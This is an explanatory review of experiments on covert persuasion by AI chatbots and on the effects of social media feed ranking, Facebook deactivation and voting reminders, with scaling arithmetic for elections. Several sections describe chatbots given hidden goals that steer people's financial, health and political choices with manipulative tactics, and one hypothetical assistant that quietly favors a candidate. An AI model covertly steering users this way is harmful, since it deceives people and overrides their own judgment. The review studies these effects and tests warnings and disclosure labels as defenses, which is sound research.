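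The timing favors the open conversation, because it came after the eight weeks and people had little time to forget it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large British study led by Kobi Hackenburg, found that 36% to 42% of an open conversation's effect remained after a month. If Kalla's effect of 0.36 faded at that rate, about 0.14 would remain, which is still four times the covert effect. Some people may also have given the answers they thought the open chatbot's designers wanted, which is less likely when nobody notices an attempt to persuade.

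The experiment covered one economic policy for eight weeks, so its result may not hold for other topics or for years of daily use. If the effect kept growing at the same rate for a year, it would reach 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on which of Kalla's two measures is extrapolated. This upper bound is generous, because earlier shifts would partly fade and an argument probably persuades fewer people each time it is repeated.

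### How often the subject comes up

A chatbot that waits for a topic can influence only the people who raise it. If it has no effect on anyone else, then

average effect = share who raise the topic × average effect on those people.

The same average of 0.034 can therefore arise in very different ways.

| Share of people who raise the policy | Effect on those people (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
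| 10% | 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.03 |

If only a tenth of the users ever raised the policy, the hidden arguments persuaded the people they reached about as well as an open conversation. If nearly everyone raised it, the arguments were weak even with repetition. For a chatbot that waits for users to raise the subject, the total effect is the same in both cases. The total would be larger in the first case for a chatbot that doesn't have to wait, either because people constantly ask about its subject or because it brings the subject up itself, at a greater risk of discovery.

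Political scientists treat exposure as a separate step in persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that voters have to receive a message before they can accept it. Most persuasion experiments skip that first step by assigning people to a conversation. When one 2026 US campaign had a chatbot text voters, only 1.7% replied, according to Tadepalli.

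Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. This argument is convincing for policies that people rarely discuss with chatbots, but less reassuring for money, health or shopping, where people start the conversation because they want advice.

### Advice with a hidden aim

Several experiments have tested chatbots whose advice serves a hidden aim. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss financial or emotional decisions with an AI assistant. Some assistants had a hidden objective that ran against the person's interests, and some of those were also given established psychological tactics. Assistants with only the hidden objective steered people's decisions nearly as well as those that also had the tactics, though the tactics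 added some influence over financial decisions.

The study had fewer than 80 people for each of three versions of the assistant. With groups that small and rates near 50%, two groups have to differ by about 16 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, so any effect the study detects is likely to be exaggerated.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published in March 2026, was much larger, covering nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, while a control group read information cards. In one version, Gemini had a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, it had a covert goal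 and instructions not to invent facts or deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants rated their belief again and decided whether to commit to an action in principle and whether to commit money.

Gemini changed both beliefs and behavior, though the results varied by topic and country. The control group read cards that also favored one side, so the comparison measures only the additional effect of a slanted conversation over slanted reading. It also doesn't isolate manipulation, because Gemini gave good reasons as well as bad ones, and both may have changed participants' minds.

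In these studies, using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make the model more successful. Together with the result from Sabour and colleagues, this suggests that much of the influence comes from a trusted adviser giving one-sided advice, and less from psychological tricks in the phrasing. The upper bound for subtle optimization in the strict sense, which changes only the presentation, is therefore probably lower than the results for covert advice would suggest.

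One small experiment did find that tuning a chatbot's delivery made it more persuasive. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot argued for a position, and in some conversations it secretly adapted its replies to signals from the person's body. The odds that someone moved toward its position were 3.2 times as high in those conversations. If half of the participants would have moved without the adaptation, that raises the share to 76%, though with only 96 conversations the confidence interval runs from 60% to 87%. The measure also counts any movement, however slight.

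In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people browsed a real catalog of e-books and chose one to receive after the experiment. Some used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Others used either a chatbot that showed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, or one instructed to persuade them to choose a sponsored book. The two chatbots had the same interface, so comparing them separates the effect of the chatbot's words from the effect of position, which the hotel experiments showed to be large by itself.

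### Why the results differ so much

The experiments with hidden aims in advice resemble one another more than any of them resembles Kalla's.

| Experiment | What people were doing | When they met the steering | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla | Using a chatbot for eight weeks | Only when the policy came up | View on a policy on which they had already taken a side |
| Sabour and colleagues | Getting help with a decision | While discussing that decision | The decision |
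| Google DeepMind | Learning about a question | During at least five turns on that question | Belief and willingness to act |
| E-book shopping | Choosing a free book | While choosing | The book they took |

In the last three experiments, every participant is exposed to the steering, and the researchers measure the result within minutes. Participants also face a question on which many people are undecided. For example, few readers have a settled opinion about which of several unfamiliar e-books to take.

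In a simple model, a chatbot's advice has less effect on people who already have a firm preference against the option it promotes. Suppose the advice multiplies the odds of choosing that option by 1.5. A person who was 50% likely to choose it becomes 60% likely, a gain of 10 percentage points. A person who was 5% likely to choose it becomes 7.3% likely, a gain of 2.3 points, which is less than a quarter as large.

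Many experiments choose people or topics that favor the chatbot. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with AI models, which could substantially raise or lower their belief in it. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the theory. Much of the increase in belief therefore came from false or misleading claims, which subtle optimization excludes. A later correction also reversed the increase.

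Geoff Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026) used even lighter questions, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some participants thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many saw little point in arguing with something they thought had no real opinion to change. This reluctance to argue would help a chatbot that persuades covertly, although people may give up an opinion about exercise more easily than one about taxes.

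The experiments also measured outcomes with little at stake. A person loses nothing by choosing a dull free e-book or changing a belief rating. DeepMind's monetary task is closer to an ordinary purchase, but its researchers kept the possible harm small for ethical reasons. None of these experiments therefore shows how easily a covertly persuasive chatbot could get someone to make a large and damaging decision.

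### Open persuasion and the role of information

Experiments with open persuasion show how far a chatbot can move people when it doesn't have to hide what it is doing. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots from four companies with short campaign videos. The chatbots raised support for tuition discounts for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, while a video raised it by 13.5. The chatbots also raised opposition to a minimum wage increase by 14 points, compared with an estimated 6 for an advertisement in an earlier study. The videos lasted a minute or less, so part of the chatbots' advantage may be that they had more time.

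Candidates are harder to promote than policies. Before the 2024 US election, researchers led by Lin had voters talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that favored either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by more than 2 points, and that the effects were larger before elections in Canada and Poland. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, puts the realistic effect of political ads on vote choice at under one percentage point.

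| Attempt to persuade | Shift | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden arguments over eight weeks | 1 | Percentage points on an economic policy |
| One open conversation after eight weeks | 21 | Percentage points on the same policy |
| Open conversation about tuition for immigrants | 20 | Percentage points of support |
| Short video about tuition for immigrants | 13.5 | Percentage points of support |
| Open conversation about the minimum wage | 14 | Percentage points of opposition |
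| Pro-Harris chatbot with Trump voters | 3.9 | Points on a 100-point preference scale |

In the contest with human experts described in the opening section, the AI moved policy views about 5 points further than the experts did, according to Tadepalli's reading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a revised account, reports that the AI had a more than threefold advantage in raising donations. Coached experts matched the AI only when it had to write at human speed and length.

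That last result is the main evidence that the advantage comes from the quantity of information. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the median participant typed 68 words and the chatbot 614. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single AI-written message, a gain of about 3 to 3.6 percentage points. In the voter study, taking facts and evidence away from the chatbots cut their effect by more than half, according to PsyPost.

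More information does not always make AI more persuasive, though. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested which parts of an AI's argument reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Telling the AI to be brief cut the average conversation from 1,226 to 588 words and the number of claims by about a third, without detectably weakening the effect. Only forbidding the AI to use evidence and reasoned counterarguments made a clear difference. Chen and colleagues found that instructions to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 to 13 points. Information may also explain changes in opinions but not in behavior. In two other experiments with 14,779 people, AI conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but giving more information did not account for the effects on behavior.

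A chatbot that hides its aim in everyday conversation can't use most of this material. Someone who asks for help with a budget might not notice a remark about the minimum wage, but would notice 600 words against raising it. When someone asks an adviser with a hidden aim about the subject it wants to influence, it can supply hundreds of words of selected facts, and the person will take them as a thorough answer. This difference probably explains much of the gap between Kalla's result and those of the advice experiments.

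### Whether people notice

People rarely detect this kind of steering. After choosing their e-books, participants in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* named the products they thought the system had promoted. When the chatbot actively pushed sponsored books, an average of 17.9% of the products each participant named were sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero. When the chatbot was also told to conceal its intent, the average fell to 9.5%.

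*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, asked 150 people to flag manipulation as it happened while they planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. At planned points, the chatbot flattered them, favored a brand, claimed human feelings, changed the content without saying so or gave harmful guidance. Four in five participants flagged none of these turns. Human coders did not always agree with the script, so some turns may have lacked the intended manipulation, but that is unlikely to explain such a low flagging rate.

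Participants who received no warning followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. This figure does not measure the effect of the steering, because every group faced the same manipulation, with no group given neutral advice for comparison. People readily follow chatbots' suggestions in any case. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a national trial with 6,474 participants in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

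Noticing that a chatbot is steering them gives people little protection. People flagged flattery 4% of the time and followed the accompanying recommendation in 77% of cases. They flagged claims of human feelings more often, 14% of the time, but still complied in 73.3% of cases. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people who correctly saw that an assistant was steering them often chose the promoted product anyway, though some of them may have wanted it regardless of the steering.

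### Warnings and disclosure

In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, an animated dog alerted some participants during the conversation whenever a separate AI model detected manipulation. These alerts lowered compliance from 71.7% to 53.7%, although participants did not flag more turns or report greater awareness. Making participants write a response to each alert did not clearly help, and neither did teaching them about the tactics beforehand. Each group had only about 30 people, so the 18-point reduction may be exaggerated.

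More detailed disclosure had a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the interface labeled manipulative replies, highlighted the wording and explained what hidden incentive it might serve. The beliefs of people who had these labels shifted 78% less toward the chatbot's objective than the beliefs of those who didn't.

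The researchers had made the chatbot subtler after interviewing 12 people who tried an early version. Participants often recognized the manipulation without help, and one felt that the chatbot was pushing but didn't know how. Even crude steering can therefore leave people uneasy but unable to say what is wrong, and the labels gave them that explanation.

Warnings before a conversation have mixed results, partly because they reveal different things. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans in which labeling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. Such a label identifies who wrote the text but not why. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that revealing a chatbot's intent to persuade does make it less persuasive. One of the disclosures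 in that study showed people the chatbot's exact instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) finds that even a general warning helps.

In the ChatGPT experiment mentioned in connection with autocomplete, the warning about partisan bias cut the chatbot's effect by 28% and made people push back more (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). *Just the Facts* found no detectable loss of persuasive effect when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them. But that test could not rule out a loss of about 6 points from an effect of about 11, so its results are also consistent with a 28% reduction, or about 3 points.

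If disclosure reduces a chatbot's effect by 28%, a chatbot that conceals its aim has about 1.4 times the influence of one that reveals it in the same conversation. If disclosure reduces the effect by 78%, the ratio is about 4.5. Concealment therefore increases influence when the chatbot can say just as much either way. In Kalla's experiment, concealment also took away most of the chatbot's chances to argue, which reduced its influence by more than hiding its aim increased it.

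The 78% may be hard to achieve outside the laboratory. The researchers wrote the chatbot's hidden objective themselves, so they knew what the warnings had to expose. Protective software on someone's phone would have to infer a company's aim from the conversation alone, which is difficult because a slanted choice of true facts can look exactly like honest advice. Smith and colleagues also caution that poorly calibrated warnings could make people distrust good information along with bad.

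## Experiments that change or remove a whole social media feed

A slanted choice of true facts is harder to spot in a social media feed than in a chatbot's answer, because other people write the posts and the software only selects and orders them. Few users could say why one post appeared above another. Facebook, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter) have tuned the order of posts for years, largely to get people to click, reply and keep scrolling.

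A/B tests and holdout groups measure only the latest changes to a feed. Replacing the whole ranking with a plain one measures the combined effect of all the tuning. Removing the feed measures a broader effect, because people also lose news from friends, advertisements and the habit of checking. If removing the feed barely changes people's opinions, the tuning alone probably has little effect on them either, unless the feed's other contents push opinions the opposite way.

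### Paying people to leave

The economist Hunt Allcott has worked on two large studies that paid people to stop using social media. The first, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends. They also knew less about the news, held less polarized views and felt better. A separate experiment, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, found effects in the same direction on knowledge and mood.

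Polarization fell modestly. The gap between the two parties' supporters on political issues shrank by 0.10 standard deviations, or about 5 percentage points on an evenly split question. Affective polarization, how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than the other, fell by 0.06 standard deviations, a change that could be due to chance.

The second study, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), was much larger. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, and recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election. The others received $25 to stay away for only the first week, so the comparison covers the remaining five weeks.

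Most people who agreed to stay off the platform did so. On a typical day, 15% to 20% of them used it, compared with nearly 90% of the control group. Facebook users who stayed on spent about 43 minutes a day in the app. Those who left moved about a quarter of that time to other social media and news apps, so the experiment partly replaced one tuned feed with others. The habit also weakened: from the end of the payments through the end of December, people who had left spent 23% less time on Facebook and 15% less on Instagram than the control group.

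The effects on knowledge and opinion were much smaller than the effects on time.

| Outcome | Effect of leaving Facebook (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of recent news | −0.098 |
| Ability to tell true claims from circulating falsehoods | +0.042 (not significant) |
| Affective polarization | −0.031 (not significant) |
| Polarization on issues | Less than 0.04 either way |
| Belief that the election was legitimate | Less than 0.04 either way |
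| Political participation | −0.167 |

Participation fell mostly because people signed fewer online petitions and posted less about politics, as would be expected after leaving Facebook. Turnout barely changed, and the data rule out an effect of more than about 1.6 percentage points. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) found that leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041.

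The effect on votes is the most striking result and one of the least certain. Allcott and colleagues counted a vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average by 0.026, as if 1.3 of every 100 participants had switched from Trump to Biden. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 switches per 100. The result narrowly missed the significance threshold they had set in advance to account for testing many outcomes. They also note that participants' opinion of Trump hardly changed, and that this change would predict less than a third of the measured change in votes.

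The participants were also unusual. Meta showed the Facebook invitation to 10.6 million people, and only 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate. Weighting corrected for differences in party, education and activity, but the sample still excluded people who would refuse to give up Facebook for $150, and Facebook may influence those people most.

### Facebook and Instagram in order of time

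A second group of experiments left people on the platform and changed only the ranking. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed (newest posts first) for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). They also worked with Meta during the 2020 election.

The new feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. On Facebook, it increased political content by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, while reducing uncivil content. But it did not significantly change political knowledge, polarization or the other main attitudes.

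Two other changes to the feed also had little effect. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment on 23,377 users that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The cut had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims. Another team reduced the number of reshared posts and again found no effect on political attitudes.

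Individual posts can still affect people as they read them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that Twitter users thought worse of the other party right after reading posts selected by the platform's engagement ranking than after posts from a chronological feed. The study measured reactions to each post, whereas Guess and colleagues measured general attitudes weeks or months into the experiment. A post can irritate someone briefly without changing their general opinion of the other party.

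### Hiding or promoting particular posts

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Selecting posts for one quality tests the effect of that quality more directly. Facebook did this in a notorious experiment on emotion, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014. For one week in 2012, the company withheld some emotional posts from the feeds of about 689,000 users without telling them. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The largest effect size was d = 0.02. With so large a sample, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the experiment measured the words people typed, which are only a rough guide to how they felt.

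Language models have since made it possible to select posts by more complicated qualities, and to do so without the platform's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; revised version published in *Science*, 2025) used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts far down some users' feeds and added more flagged posts to other users' feeds.

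People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. If the standard deviation of ratings is about 25 degrees, both effects have a Cohen's d of roughly 0.1. Each is about as large as the average change in American partisan hostility over three years. While scrolling, people who saw fewer of the posts also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported about 5 points more, but these differences were gone in the survey after the experiment.

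About three quarters of the participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so the influence was subtle in practice. But as with the covert chatbots, choosing which arguments people see changes content as well as presentation.

The measurements are also imprecise, with confidence intervals of about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warming and 0.2 to 4.8 for the cooling. One treatment removed 91% of the flagged posts and the other added only 23%, yet the two effects were about the same size. Perhaps the added posts were more conspicuous, or chance made one effect look larger than it was.

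In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried the method for longer and on more platforms. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They compared the normal feeds with five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers. One alternative promoted compassionate or curious posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another inserted articles from 95 credible news organizations with varied politics.

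On average across the five feeds, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The two feeds just described reduced polarization most, by 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. Three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly, so the evidence for any single one is modest, although the estimated effect of every feed was to reduce polarization. Support for partisan violence, news knowledge and well-being did not measurably change.

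Six months of reranking therefore moved people no further than one week had in the earlier experiment. This suggests that the effect of a changed feed levels off early, but the two experiments are only loosely comparable. Piccardi and colleagues told people to use X only in a web browser, while Stray and colleagues could not alter the feeds on people's phones, where most social media use takes place. The two teams also ranked posts by different qualities.

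### Switching X's algorithm on and off

None of these experiments tested what happens when people start using a tuned feed. Such a test became possible in the summer of 2023, when X let its users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one. Some in each group switched feeds and some stayed, so the experiment separately measured the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

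| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on (percentage points) | Turning it off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. It had no detectable effect on which party they supported or on affective polarization.

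A plausible explanation for the asymmetry is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and conservatives and fewer than half as many by news organizations. Some people began to follow the accounts whose posts it showed them. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so these people would continue to see them after turning the algorithm off. The researchers found that people who had switched to the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched.

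But only 24% of users had chosen the chronological feed, and they were older and better educated on average than the rest. Reweighting the sample to adjust for such differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot adjust for differences in personality. Someone who has deliberately avoided an algorithm might react to it more strongly than most people would.

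The group that switched to the algorithm was also fairly small, so the estimates have wide margins of error. The true effect on the Zelensky question could be anywhere from 1.8 to 13 points. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly at all among Democrats, so the feed seems to have pushed people further in the direction they already leaned.

A shift of 5 to 7 points from a feed people use every day is still far more than the 1 point Kalla found after eight weeks of hidden arguments from a chatbot. Political posts made up about half of the algorithmic feed, so people did not have to raise the subject themselves. They also saw the same opinions from many accounts, which may be more convincing than hearing them from one adviser.

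### What these experiments could miss

**Time.** Five weeks away from a feed may undo only part of what years of use have done. Suppose a feed's influence fades by half every h weeks once a person leaves. After t weeks away, the experiment picks up

measured effect = full effect × (1 − 2^(−t/h)).

The 2020 election study measured a drop of 0.031 standard deviations in affective polarization after five weeks, with a confidence interval extending to 0.062. The table shows the full effect that each number would imply.

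| Time for half the influence to fade | Full effect, from 0.031 | Full effect, from 0.062 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 3 months | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 1 year | 0.48 | 0.96 |

The full effect of 0.48 in the last row is hard to believe. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, according to an estimate that Allcott and colleagues cite. At that rate, it rose by about 0.3 standard deviations between 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, and 2020. An effect of 0.48 would mean that Facebook increased polarization among its users by more than that total rise, while something else greatly reduced it. The full effect could therefore be several times as large as the one measured in short experiments, but for polarization it is probably not much above 0.3. No comparable check exists for opinions that nobody has tracked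 for decades.

**The feed has already shaped its users.** This almost certainly limits what the chronological feed experiments on Facebook and Instagram could detect. Users had spent years choosing friends, pages and groups with an algorithm's help, and they kept those connections. On X, an experiment that only turned the algorithm off would have found no political effect and missed the 0.12 effect of turning it on. Leaving a platform avoids part of this problem because people also stop seeing the accounts they follow, but opinions they have already formed may remain.

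Experiments that change the feeds of individual users miss the influence a ranking has through other people. Someone who leaves Facebook still talks to friends who use it and still hears from politicians and journalists who write with its ranking in mind. If the ranking rewards angry posts and politicians become angrier in response, both the treatment and control groups hear them, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the effect. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the chronological-feed experiment. For the same reason, Stray and colleagues expect their own effects would grow if a whole platform adopted one of their rankings. None of the experiments puts an upper bound on this influence. To measure it, a platform would have to change the feed for whole towns or countries and compare them with others. The result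 would measure the total effect on a population more than the effect on any one person, because the influence works through what people say to one another.

Platforms have mostly tuned their feeds to hold attention, so any effect on opinion is a by-product. A feed built to change opinions might do more. Ads do aim to persuade, and a Cato Institute research brief summarizes an experiment on political ads on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, which found that they had at most a minimal impact on political outcomes. That result is somewhat reassuring, but ads fill only a small part of a feed, and people recognize them as ads.

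The reranking experiments come closer because their designers wanted to change attitudes, but they moved people by only about 2 degrees. However, the designers picked their ranking rules in advance, whereas an optimizer would try hundreds of rankings and keep whichever changed the most minds. A large platform has enough users to do that. By the sample-size formula for A/B tests, detecting a shift of 0.03 standard deviations takes about 18,000 survey answers per version, so comparing a hundred rankings would take about 1.8 million. The best two of the five feeds that Stray and colleagues tested beat the average by about 0.016 standard deviations, and some of that was probably luck. Five attempts are too few to tell how much further a search over a hundred rankings would get.

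## Observed campaigns and the arithmetic of scale

Small shifts in behavior add up to large totals when a platform repeats them across millions of users. Facebook once tested a small change on that scale, and researchers used public voting records to measure the effect in votes.

### Facebook's voting reminder

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook put a notice at the top of the feed of nearly every adult American who logged in. The notice encouraged people to vote, linked to a polling-place finder and had a button reading "I Voted". It also showed photos of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports that about 60 million users saw the full notice, a random 611,000 saw it without the photos, and another 613,000 saw no notice.

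The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. The full notice raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with no notice, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.72. The notice without photos had no measurable effect, though that estimate could be off by half a point either way. The photos are also the part closest to subtle optimization, because few people would say they voted because of six tiny pictures, even though the notice itself openly asked them to vote.

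Multiplying 0.39% by 60 million users gives 234,000 extra votes, yet Bond and colleagues attribute only about 60,000 to the notice itself. They counted only users whose names they could find in the voting records, and those records covered about 40% of registered voters, so the sum is

0.0039 × 6.3 million / 0.40 ≈ 61,000.

This cautiously assumes that the notice had no effect on anyone they could not match.

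Another 280,000 votes came through friends. A user was 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote for each close friend who saw the full notice. Close friends were the people a user interacted with most on the site, and the average user had about ten. Other Facebook friends made no difference to voting. The total of 340,000 votes equals 0.14% of the voting-age population.

Four fifths of that total comes from the estimate for friends, which is barely statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the friends' contribution could be from 60,000 to 500,000 votes.

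Facebook repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) matched 15 million users and found that turnout rose by 0.17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 gave a more precise estimate of 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated a total of 270,000 extra votes, two thirds of them through friends. A smaller effect per person is unsurprising, because more people vote in presidential elections anyway and campaigns send the rest many reminders.

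A laboratory study of similar reminders shows how much results depend on which outcome is measured. In *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, 267 people used a simulated Facebook that displayed reminders about a special election. The number who had heard of the election rose from 55 to 131, an increase of 28 percentage points, compared with 2 points in an equally large control group. Seeing a reminder can be enough to make someone aware of an election, but voting also takes effort on another day.

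Extra turnout helps a party only if more of the extra voters favor it than favor its opponent. If 55% of the 340,000 extra voters had favored one party and the rest the other, the first party would have gained a net 34,000 votes nationwide. A platform that showed the notice only to one party's supporters could have given that party nearly all the extra votes. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

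### Home energy reports

Letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbors' also have small effects that add up. A 2% cut is hard to notice on one electricity bill, but across a million homes it saves as much power as 20,000 homes use.

The letters are visible, but people seem to underestimate their influence. In a California study by Jessica Nolan and colleagues (2008), telling people that their neighbors saved energy changed their behavior more than giving them other reasons to conserve, although people rated it the least motivating. The comparison with neighbors is fairly subtle if subtlety is judged by whether someone would name the influence afterwards.

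In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), Hunt Allcott compared 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households. The first ten substantially overstated the savings in the next 101, because utilities in environmentally minded areas had adopted the letters earlier and their customers responded more strongly. Multiplying an early result by a whole population therefore risks overstating the total effect.

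### An illustrative election

Suppose that 100 million people vote, 30 million of them use an AI assistant that quietly favors one candidate, and 1% of those users switch to that candidate from the opponent. These numbers are invented, although eight weeks of hidden arguments also produced a 1-point shift on a policy question in Kalla's experiment. The 300,000 switches would move the margin by 600,000 votes, or 0.6 percentage points, because each one takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. In the 2020 presidential election, the margins in Arizona and Georgia were both smaller than that.

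The general formula is

shift in margin = 2 × r × s × v × d × (1 − c),

where r is the share of voters who use the assistant, s the share of those users whose view changes, v the share of changed views that turn into changed votes, d the share of the effect that lasts until election day and c the share that rival persuaders cancel. The example sets v and d to 1 and c to 0, which is generous to the assistant.

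| Change to the example | Net votes that change sides | Shift in the margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | 0.6 |
| The assistant reaches 3 million voters | 30,000 | 0.06 |
| One changed view in four becomes a changed vote | 75,000 | 0.15 |
| 40% of the effect lasts until election day | 120,000 | 0.24 |
| Rivals cancel two thirds of the effect | 100,000 | 0.2 |
| All four of these changes together | 1,000 | 0.002 |
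| 6% of users change sides, with nothing else altered | 1,800,000 | 3.6 |

The assistant's political reach is probably well below its full user base, because many people never discuss politics with it. The number of changed votes could be even smaller than the number of changed views. Kalla's 1-point effect was on views about an economic policy, and few people choose a candidate on one policy alone.

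The 40% for decay matches the share of an open conversation's effect that remained after a month in Hackenburg's British study. An assistant that people use every day could keep renewing its influence, so decay limits its effect less than that of a single advertisement.

Cancellation depends on how many assistants there are and which way they lean. If a second assistant with 20 million users pushes just as hard for the other candidate, only a third of the net effect remains. If one assistant dominates, or all of them lean the same way because their makers trained them on similar text, almost nothing cancels. Opponents usually counter campaign spending, but a slant that nobody has noticed may go unopposed.

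The last row uses 6 points, the top of the rough interval around Kalla's result. The answers in the bottom two rows differ by a factor of 1,800, so multiplication alone is not enough to tell whether a slanted assistant would matter.

### Whether small effects accumulate

In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019), David Funder and Daniel Ozer consider a correlation of 0.05, which is a Cohen's d of about 0.1, very small for a single event but potentially important in the not very long run. They use baseball as an example. A batter's skill has a correlation of only about 0.06 with whether he gets a hit on a particular attempt, but he bats hundreds of times a season, and over that many attempts skill makes a large difference.

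Friedrich Götz and colleagues argue more broadly in *Small Effects* (2022) that most human behavior has many causes, each of which can contribute only a little, and that a field rewarding large effects encourages exaggerated ones. The piranha theorem supports the first claim.

Farid Anvari and colleagues replied in *Not All Effects Are Indispensable* that anyone can defend any effect, however tiny, by saying it might add up. Researchers should instead show that the particular effect does add up. It might not if people get used to the stimulus, or if other influences reverse the effect before the next exposure.

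A simple model shows what the disagreement turns on. If a message moves opinion by a points each week, and a share k of the accumulated effect survives from one week to the next, the total approaches

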